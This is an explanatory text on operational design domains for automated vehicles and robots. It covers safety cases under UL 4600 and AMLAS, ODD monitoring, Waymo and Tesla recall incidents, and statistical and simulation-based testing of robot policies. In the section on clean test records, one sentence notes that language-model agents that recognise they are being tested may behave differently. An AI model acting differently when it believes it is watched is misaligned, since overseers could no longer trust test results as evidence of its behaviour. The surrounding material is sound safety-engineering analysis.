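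Rail had no equivalent of ISO 34503 when Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon adapted the road hierarchy for trains in 2024. They kept some attributes, redesigned or removed others, and added new ones. A train cannot swerve and needs a long distance to stop, so on-board sensors are useful mainly when it runs on sight, as in shunting, at a speed that lets the driver stop for whatever comes into view. On other lines, signalling equipment normally keeps two trains from occupying the same section of track. A rail developer can write "no other train on this section" into the ODD and rely on that equipment to make it true, whereas the shuttle's developer has no similar way to keep horses off the loop.

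### Limiting a safety case to the ODD

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the safety case as the basis of UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that the older car standards, which address hardware and software failures and functional shortcomings, are insufficient for SAE levels 3 to 5.

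UL 4600 leaves the choice of technology to the developer. UL explains that a developer can use any sensors but must argue credibly that they detect and classify relevant objects within the limits of the ODD. For the shuttle, the developer would have to argue that it detects pedestrians on the loop in daylight and in rain below 2.5 mm per hour. The developer doesn't have to show that it detects them at night, but does need evidence that the shuttle won't carry passengers then.

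Developers also have to state some exclusions explicitly. An extract from UL 4600 on GlobalSpec describes a fire where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses lie across the road, and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The standard covers such scenes, so if a vehicle is safe only on orderly streets, its developer must disclaim disorderly ones in the safety case. UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to its lists of topics.

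AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, applies the same kind of argument to a single machine-learned component. The developer works through six stages (scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) and writes part of the argument at each.

For the shuttle, the developer could start with the danger of hitting someone on a crossing. The vehicle as a whole must then stop for pedestrians, so the detector must find every pedestrian within 20 metres in the ODD's range of light and rain. The training images must therefore include people near crossings in light down to 1,000 lux and in rain up to the limit. Testers verify the detector on images its developers have not seen, and then someone checks that it still meets its requirement inside the vehicle. If the hospital later wants a service at dusk, the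 developer has to extend the data, the tests and the argument as well as change the illumination row in the table.

### From "tested" to "competent"

Suppose the shuttle passes all its tests. To infer that it is competent throughout its ODD, the developer needs four premises:

1. The ODD names every condition that affects performance.
2. The tests cover the combinations of those conditions.
3. Performance is even between the tested points.
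4. The test conditions match the conditions of use.

The list of conditions is especially hard to defend for a learned policy, because it can depend on features that nobody listed. Li and colleagues' robot arm, for instance, failed more often when only the background changed. Engineers who write a braking rule by hand know that it uses speed and distance. The shuttle's pedestrian detector receives whole images, and training may have made its output depend on the colour of a coat, the paving pattern or the shadow under a person, none of which is in the shuttle's table.

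ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or event that a vehicle may meet. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, add that experts find the relations between conditions especially hard to specify, for instance where they depend on the weather. They propose to derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation x_i gets an affinity function α_i(x), which equals 1 at that situation and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a new situation x to the whole ODD is

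α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x)).

If two recorded situations each give a new one an affinity of 0.5 and the rest give it none, the total is 0.75. The new situation is inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold, which the developer sets so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of held-out situations known to belong inside. If the total is too high for a situation known to be outside, the program narrows the functions that contribute most until the total is low enough.

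This method can capture relations that an expert would miss, such as a safe speed that depends on both rain and slope. But it can only use parameters that someone chose to record, so the ODD cannot include the colour of pedestrians' coats if nobody recorded it.

A better reply is to restrict the setting so that unlisted features hardly vary. The shuttle passes the same paving and buildings on every trip, so its developer doesn't need to know whether the detector depends on them, provided the tests took place on the same loop. A fixed route is therefore much easier to defend than "urban roads in daylight". The restriction doesn't help with coats, though, because they still vary on a fixed route, and it stops helping with the paving once a contractor resurfaces the road.

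### Combinations and the gaps between tests

Even with a complete list, the tests must also cover combinations of conditions, such as a cyclist in the rain, and there are soon too many combinations to test. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots on climbing or descending to avoid a collision. Its ODD was described with only five variables: the height difference between two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until their closest approach and the previous advice. Dividing these variables into intervals produced 55,296,000 combinations.

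They responded by removing combinations they judged irrelevant to safety. Giving the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed a single interval each left 192,000 combinations. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level and their own climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so it can close about 533 feet in ten seconds. They count anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so a height difference above about 633 feet is safe over that time. Removing those encounters, and ones where the aircraft were moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of earlier simulation data covered 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. They had not collected the data for this purpose, but it shows how little a large number of tests may cover. The method also lists the missing combinations, so testers can fill the gaps.

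Removing physically impossible collisions is sound, but the other reductions are questionable. Most of the decrease came from fixing two variables, so even complete coverage would leave out encounters in which one aircraft climbs towards the other. Encounters where the aircraft are moving apart may also matter. An aircraft that is below another and descending is safe if it keeps descending, but faulty advice to climb could send it back into danger. Leaving out these encounters assumes that the system won't give such advice, which the tests should establish.

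Stefani and colleagues also count a combination as covered after a single run, even though one combination spans 30 feet of height difference, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time. The advice might be right at one end of these intervals and wrong at the other. They accept this and compare it with a known limit of software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if it disturbs the program's state and the disturbance reaches the output. They also point out that inputs close together in the ODD can be far apart in the model's internal representation.

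One reply is to use narrower intervals where mistakes are most dangerous. Another is to use formal methods, which can prove that a property holds at every point in a region but are often hard to apply to large networks. Both replies are more convincing for VerticalCAS, which works from five numbers, than for a policy that works from images. For the shuttle, the combination "daylight, rain of 1 to 2 mm per hour, one pedestrian" includes a child in a costume, a patient in a wheelchair and a nurse half hidden by a parked van. To separate these cases, the developer would have to add more conditions to the list, because narrower rain intervals would not distinguish them.

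### When tests differ from use

The people in a test may differ from the people the shuttle meets later. Suppose the developer's own staff play the pedestrians, and 95% of them wear high-visibility jackets, compared with 5% of people at the hospital. The shuttle stops correctly for 99.9% of people with a jacket and 98% of people without one. Its success rate is then

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.98 ≈ 99.8%

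in the tests and

0.05 × 0.999 + 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 98.1%

at the hospital. Failures rise from about 2 per 1,000 crossings to about 19, although everyone involved counts as a pedestrian under the ODD.

The natural remedy is to test on the loop itself, with a safety driver on board and the hospital's real visitors on the crossings. If the test trips are a fair sample of later trips, their success rate is a good estimate of the average in use, even if the ODD leaves out some conditions, such as jackets. But the average can be high even if the shuttle nearly always fails at one crossing, and a few months of summer trips won't include low winter sun.

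Sampling trips as they occur also conflicts with covering every combination. Stefani and colleagues weight all combinations equally and acknowledge that this may direct effort to rare ones. They contrast this with an older software testing method that samples inputs according to how the program is used. A developer needs both kinds of test, because a representative sample of trips may include no cyclist in the rain, and equally weighted tests don't measure the failure rate that passengers will experience.

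Even a fair sample goes out of date. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how, after deployment, they will detect falling performance and data drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs. If the hospital opens a children's ward beside the loop, the shuttle will meet many more small pedestrians than it did in its tests. Every trip will still be inside the ODD, so a monitor that checks only the conditions in the table will not raise an alarm.

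## Recognising an exit from the declared domain

A vehicle can stay inside its operational design domain (ODD) only if it, or someone supervising it, can detect when a declared condition no longer holds. In the simplest design, a program checks several times a second whether each condition is within its permitted range. For the hospital shuttle, the program would check position, light and recent rainfall. If any of these is out of range, the shuttle has left its ODD and should end the trip safely.

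The program also has to recognise an exit before the vehicle reaches it. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second and needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². If it recognises a closed lane from only 100 metres away, it must brake harder, change lanes or enter the closure. Developers therefore add forecasts, maps and notices of planned roadworks, so that the vehicle can avoid a road before it comes within range of the sensors.

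### Measured and interpreted conditions

Sensors measure some conditions directly. For others, the vehicle has to interpret a scene.

| Condition | How a vehicle can check it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellite positioning and a map | The map is out of date |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | The wheels slip |
| Rain | A windscreen sensor or a weather service | Rain is heavier a mile ahead |
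| Planned closure | Notices from the road authority | The crew starts early or closes a different lane |
| Closed lane or ramp | A perception model that recognises cones and signs | The model misses the cones |
| Flooded lane | A perception model that recognises standing water | The surface hides the depth |

A vehicle's driving software normally relies on learned perception models to interpret the scene. If a model misses a row of cones, the software treats the lane as open. An ODD monitor that uses the same model's output also misses the cones, so it raises no alarm when one is needed.

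A monitor can recognise more exits from the declared domain if it has a source of information independent of the perception model. Suppose the model misses one closed lane in 100 and the road authority's notices omit one in ten. If the misses are independent, a monitor that uses both sources misses one closure in 1,000, while one that uses only the model's output misses one in 100. Real misses are probably not fully independent, since a crew that closes a lane in a hurry may put out fewer cones and also file no notice.

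Developers can also replace a condition that needs interpretation with a cruder, measurable one. They can exclude all freeways instead of closed lanes, driving during storm warnings instead of on flooded lanes, or driving during school hours instead of near school buses. The vehicle then needs only a map, a weather feed or a clock to check the condition, but it gives up many trips that it would have completed safely.

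### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback is the safe behaviour a system adopts when it can no longer continue its task. The result is a minimal risk condition, the SAE J3016 term for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 4, the system must manage failures and stop safely by itself, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

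UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires level 3 lane-keeping systems to ask the driver to take over when they approach their limits. If the driver doesn't respond, the system waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which slows the car to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The United States does not apply this regulation, and its federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, relies largely on recalls and crash reports. California also requires a permit, for which a manufacturer must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the areas in their declared ODD. A map is enough to keep a vehicle within those areas, but not to keep it out of closed lanes or deep water.

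Stopping can itself put a vehicle in danger. During a flash flood in Atlanta in May 2026, a passenger's robotaxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported. The car had to judge whether the car park was safe, the same kind of judgement that had been difficult on the road. On a freeway, a car that stops in a live lane risks being hit from behind, so a system that stops at every suspected closure creates a hazard.

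Robotaxis can also request help from a remote assistant, a person who gives the vehicle information or advice, usually without driving it. This adds human judgement, but only as fast as people can answer. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. So many Waymo robotaxis requested confirmation at once that answers slowed and some cars blocked junctions.

### Closed freeway lanes

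In June 2026, Waymo recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. According to its amended recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), on 11 and 19 April six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

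The Phoenix cars come closest to an unrecognised exit, if their ODD excluded closed roads. The recall report doesn't include the ODD, so we can't tell from it whether closed roads were excluded. Under the ISO 34503 convention, an ODD that names freeways includes their roadworks unless the developer excludes them. If the developer didn't, meeting a closed ramp was inside the ODD and driving onto it was a mistake. A better ODD monitor might not have helped any Bay Area car that recognised the cones but gave priority to another hazard.

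Waymo addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight against other hazards and made cars slow down when they detect they may be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures, which doesn't depend on a car recognising cones, and made more remote assistance available. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury. On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the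 state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard".

To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain", according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV therefore appears to treat construction zones as inside the ODD, which would make these failures of competence rather than exits from the domain. Waymo's interim remedy, in a new recall of 4,488 vehicles, is to keep them off freeways, which replaces a condition the cars could not interpret reliably with one they can check on a map.

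### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. Perception had at least partly worked, but detecting the dangerous condition did not trigger a fallback.

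The same day, before it had a permanent remedy, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation", using weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The report calls these exclusions "additional", so the scope already had some, but it doesn't list the earlier ones. The April flood may have been outside the ODD, in which case the car detected the exit but responded badly. Otherwise, the car mishandled a condition within its ODD.

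The new boundary failed a month later, on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour and stranded several cars (AJC, 2026). Waymo told AJC that only one needed recovery. The Next Web points out that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo said official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs did not keep its cars off the flooded roads.

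Atlanta is the clearest example here of an unrecognised exit. Waymo had excluded times and places with a raised flood risk, but its cars were still driving after the risk rose. The public accounts don't give Waymo's exact definition of a raised risk, so the storm may have stayed below its threshold until it was too late. A weather forecast is also a poor substitute for recognising water, because it would give no warning of a burst water main. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to one.

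### School buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing, then drove around it, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, based on its talks with Waymo and the roughly two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving at the time.

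Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software could treat a car waiting for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car off. Waymo's recall report for 3,067 vehicles, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), lists 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

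Nothing in this account suggests that the cars left the ODD, so a monitor that checked location, weather and light would have had nothing to flag. The cars typically recognised the bus and began to yield correctly. An update to prediction had shrunk the competence envelope without changing the declared domain.

A different failure occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the fix. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus, including the robotaxi, but have not yet determined the probable cause. The car had stopped and sent the right question,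 so the failure belongs to the whole system, including the assistant.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The first known incident came eight weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened about 50 weeks after, or about 40 excluding the summer holiday. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, a constant number of incidents per school week would put five in six of them after the fix. A bare majority would mean that the weekly number had fallen, even without adjusting for any growth in mileage. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says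 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public version of the filing, so outsiders can't work out the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

As a simpler safeguard, Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations, asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. This limit would have put most school buses outside the ODD, and Waymo could have enforced it with a clock. It would also have taken robotaxis off the streets during some of the busiest hours of the day.

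Waymo's second recall of November 2026 was for a similar fault. Its cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals, Rivers reports. Waymo had fixed this fault before it filed the notice. In both cases, the car had to recognise when the reason to stop had ended, as well as the reason itself.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road and take over when needed. Tesla's manual described the steering feature as meant for limited-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. After investigating a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

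NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had examined 106 crashes in some detail. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be use of the system on unsuitable roads or in poor grip or visibility. These uses were probably outside the ODD, which Tesla had declared but not enforced. A map could have revealed at least the unsuitable roads.

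Other crashes happened on the highways that Autopilot was meant for. NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A fire engine parked in a highway lane is rare but inside the ODD, and Autopilot mishandled it. The fallback also failed, because it depended on the driver and the system did too little to keep the driver attentive.

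Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to add more alerts and checks on the driver. NHTSA opened a recall query four months later, partly because crashes had continued after the update. Waymo's cars have no human driver, which makes their failures easier to attribute to the system but also means there was no driver who might have noticed the cones.

### Crash rates and missing denominators

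Despite these cases, there is evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In a 2025 study by Waymo researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Rivers reports a more recent Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

Both findings can be true. The closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 and the school-bus incidents behind the 2025 recall endangered workers or children but caused no collisions, so they did not add to the crash rate. The 2025 study also excluded freeways, where Waymo's construction-zone failures occurred.

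A low average crash rate can hide a weakness in specific conditions. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes and robotaxis have five over the same distance. If one robotaxi mile in a thousand is near a closed lane, and robotaxis crash there at ten times the average human rate, those miles account for only one of the five crashes, and the fleet still has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall. The comparison may also make a fleet that stops in storms look safer than it is, if the human benchmark includes bad weather.

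Federal crash reports include a field labelled "Within ODD", but the company reporting the crash fills it in, and a one-word answer doesn't identify which conditions the company checked or how. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of one such report, has "Yes" in that field for a Waymo crash on a freeway in clear weather. Platform Aeronaut has another "Yes" for a crash on a street in the rain. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything may not appear in these reports at all.

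The most serious gap is the missing count of times that cars handled the same condition well. Eleven closed-lane incidents would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars had met 1,100 closures, and 0.01% if they had met 110,000. A rate of 1% would suggest that closures lie outside any sensible competence envelope, while 0.01% might compare well with human drivers. Waymo did publish such a count after the San Francisco power cut, reporting that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day.

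The company could not reliably count encounters with closed lanes from its cars' logs alone. A car that fails to recognise a closure also fails to log it, so the count would miss some of the encounters that matter. Someone would have to start from the road authority's list of closures and check what each passing car did.

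## Locating the boundary by testing

Unlike the public record of Waymo's closed-lane incidents, a test gives a count of successes as well as failures. The developer sets up the conditions, runs the policy a known number of times and records every result. How precisely the results locate the edge of the competence envelope depends on how many trials the developer can run and which conditions they cover.

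### How much a clean record proves

A policy that passes every trial may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, this chance first drops below 5% at the 299th trial, since 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495. A developer who sees 299 clean trials can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The general formula is

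n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. In the other direction, ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and a single clean trial with one of up to 95%.

This means that a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. If twenty developers each test a policy that fails in 1% of trials, about one of them will see no failures.

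If a developer decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the number of trials required for the same bound rises to 473. Retraining after a failure produces a new policy, so the count starts again from zero. Repeating only the failed trial would show that the new policy can pass it, but not that its failure rate is below 1%.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of deployment. Three hundred rollouts with one block in one place support a claim only about that block in that place. The policy also has to behave in the test as it will afterwards, but language-model agents that recognise they are being tested may behave differently.

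### Too many combinations

If the developer only wants the average failure rate, the number of attributes doesn't matter. Passing all of 299 tests drawn at random from the conditions of use gives the same bound on that rate whether two attributes vary or two hundred. But to find the edge of the envelope, the developer needs the failure rate for each combination of conditions.

Eight attributes with five levels each make 5^8 = 390,625 combinations, and running 299 trials of each would take about 117 million trials. An arm that completes one trial a minute would need 222 years. Simulators are much faster. One recent project ran 30,000 simulated trials in under 14 hours on a single workstation. At that speed, a thousand workstations would finish in a little over two days. But four more five-level attributes would multiply the work by 625, and the same machines would need almost four years.

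Even the full 117 million trials would leave errors. If the policy had exactly a 1% probability of failing each trial at every combination, about 19,000 combinations would still have no failures by chance.

Developers therefore test a small share of the combinations and assume that similar conditions give similar results. One way to choose that share is space-filling sampling, which spreads the trials as evenly as possible. A common version, Latin hypercube sampling, works like this:

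1. Choose the number of trials, n, and divide the range of each attribute into n equal intervals.
2. Pick one random value from each interval.
3. Shuffle the list of values separately for each attribute.
4. Build the first trial from the first value in every list, the second trial from the second values, and so on.

Suppose five trials test blocks from 0 to 1 kg in light from 0 to 1,000 lux. Each trial uses a different fifth of the weight range and a different fifth of the light range. A full grid would take 25 trials, one for each combination, so these five trials leave 20 combinations untested. The shuffle that pairs weights with light levels may never put a heavy block in dim light. With eight attributes at five levels each, 10,000 trials can test at most 2.6% of the combinations.

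Boundary-focused sampling adds a second batch of trials where the first batch gave mixed results. Another success where the policy nearly always succeeds adds little information. The outcome of a trial with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest where success and failure are equally likely, so trials there do the most to locate the 50% line.

### ROBOGATE's friction and mass boundary

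*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used both methods to map where simulated arms fail at picking up and placing objects. The attributes were the object's friction, mass, balance, size and shape, its placement, the number of obstacles, and errors in the arm's joint positions. The first stage used Latin hypercube sampling for 20,000 simulations, half with a Franka Panda arm and two-fingered gripper and half with a UR5e arm and suction gripper. Only five attributes varied for the UR5e.

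For the second stage, a program divided the Franka's range for each continuous attribute into ten bins and calculated the success rate in each. It kept the range spanned by bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, then ran 10,000 more Franka simulations inside those ranges. It used 30% of them for heavy, slippery objects, where success fell most steeply. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of its first-stage runs and 63.9% of its second-stage runs. Neither figure predicts a customer's success rate, because both depend on the conditions the program chose.

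Kim then fitted a logistic regression to the Franka's 20,000 runs, using friction μ and mass m in kilograms:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm,

where P is the probability of success. Setting P to 0.5 makes the left side zero and gives the boundary

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The same regression also gives the friction needed for a higher success rate. The highest friction in the simulations was 1.2.

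| Object's mass | Friction needed for 50% success | Friction needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 | Above the tested range |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 | Above the tested range |
| 1.5 kg | Above the tested range | Above the tested range |

(Kim's text has 0.62 for the 1 kg object, but the published formula gives 0.82.)

A boundary at 50% success is easy to locate but too lenient for most uses. Kim suggests a friction above 0.49 as an operating limit for the Franka, but about half the runs fail at that value. For the lightest and least slippery object in the tested range, the regression predicts 94.6% success. This is below the 95% required at ε = 0.05, so the competence envelope is empty under this model. The model averages over obstacles and the other attributes, so the arm may do better with a light, rough object on a clear table, but a developer would have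 to test that separately.

A larger regression using all eight attributes predicted which runs would fail with an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.754 without the second stage. It is unclear how much of this gain came from choosing runs near the boundary and how much from having more runs, because Kim gives 0.754 both for the first-stage data and for 20,000 evenly spread runs.

The method for finding the boundary can also miss small pockets of failure. For example, an arm might always drop objects that are in both the heaviest fifth and the most slippery fifth, and never drop anything else. In an even sample, the arm would succeed with 80% of the heaviest objects and 80% of the most slippery ones. No bin would have a success rate between 30% and 70%, so the program would find no boundary and fall back on ranges that Kim set by hand. Binning pairs of attributes would reveal this pocket, but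 not one that depends on three attributes.

Kim's results also call for caution because the work comes from a company, AgentAI, and concerns its own tool. Kim mapped a scripted controller, not a learned policy, so the results show how the sampling works but not how smooth a learned policy's boundary is.

Kim tested seven VLA models on a separate set of 68 scenarios. All seven scored 0%, while the scripted controller scored 100%. One of the models, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts in a different simulator. With no successes in 68 trials, the success rate is below 4.3% at 95% confidence, but only for this test set-up.

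The set-up may partly explain why every VLA model scored zero, even in the easiest scenarios. The two simulators differ in rendering, contact physics, objects and cameras, and Kim's program converted every model's output into joint movements using the same fixed scale. An error in the camera view or the scale could be enough to reduce every model's score to zero. Kim argues that the scripted controller's perfect score rules out a faulty pipeline, but that controller doesn't depend on turning camera images into movements, so it could succeed even if that part was wrong. A fairer test would first check that at least one VLA model can complete an easy task in the new simulator, perhaps after training on some demonstrations from it.

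### Searching for the likeliest failure

Latin hypercube sampling sets the conditions at the start of a run. Some failures depend instead on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who steps out, hesitates and turns back. Adaptive stress testing looks for such sequences in simulation. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, defines the aim as finding the most likely path to a failure, and the method needs no knowledge of how the system works inside. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop:

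1. A search program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies it, and the system under test reacts.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program receives a reward based on both, and uses reinforcement learning to choose better disturbances next time.

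*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal as an optimisation problem. The search program chooses disturbances a_0, …, a_t to

maximise P(s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where s_0 to s_t are the states of the simulator and E is the set of failures. For the hospital shuttle, one path to a collision might be a single sensor dropout with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Another might be five small errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 3, or 1 in 243 together. The search should settle on the five small errors, even though a human tester would probably think of the dropout first.

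Lee used the method to find near mid-air collisions that a prototype avoidance system failed to prevent. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, looked for inconsistencies in the paths that an aircraft's flight computer predicts. They found more failures, and likelier ones, than the baseline methods did. The results also depend on the search algorithm. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search, and did so more efficiently.

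Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Developers could use it to compare two releases of the same software. It might catch a change like the update that led Waymo's cars to drive around school buses, provided the simulator included school buses.

"Likely" here means likely according to the simulator. If the simulator's pedestrians change speed more randomly than real ones, the search may return a collision that would almost never happen. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret, because a better search program might still find one. The zero-failure formula doesn't apply, because the disturbances were not random draws from the conditions of use.

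### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers often test VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 2023. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A score above 90% therefore measures performance only in a small region around the training data.

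One study tested three VLA models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, while changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO dropped to 0% in the worst conditions. Changes of position and task lowered success rates the most, while the effect of other changes varied between models. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at around 0.4. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never succeeded.

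Zhou and colleagues also looked at what the arm did when it failed. Told to pick up the salad dressing, it picked up a tin of soup that they had put where the dressing had been. When they removed the object, it closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it fetched the salad dressing as usual. They conclude that the models had memorised movements, which is hard to dispute for these cases. The failures on changed tasks are weaker evidence, because a developer may never have claimed the policy could do those tasks.

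In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Here are the success rates of three of the models, in per cent.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Background texture | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
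| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, though some moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance. The order of the rows is still informative, because a developer who tested only backgrounds and lighting would think the envelope much wider than it is.

A high score in one row doesn't show why the policy succeeded. OpenVLA-OFT seemed robust to reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. In one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to keep fetching the original object. Rewording had little effect because the policy largely ignored the instruction. A similar check explained the lighting results. With the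 main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts because they also had a wrist camera.

Fei and colleagues then tested whether developers can measure each change separately and multiply the effects. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction works out as

Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

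Δ is zero when the effects of two changes multiply. For example, if success is 90% without changes and 60% with either change alone, multiplying predicts 40% with both. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, Δ was consistently negative, so pairs did more harm than multiplying predicts. Testing one condition at a time therefore overestimates the envelope, so a developer can't rely on it to avoid testing combinations.

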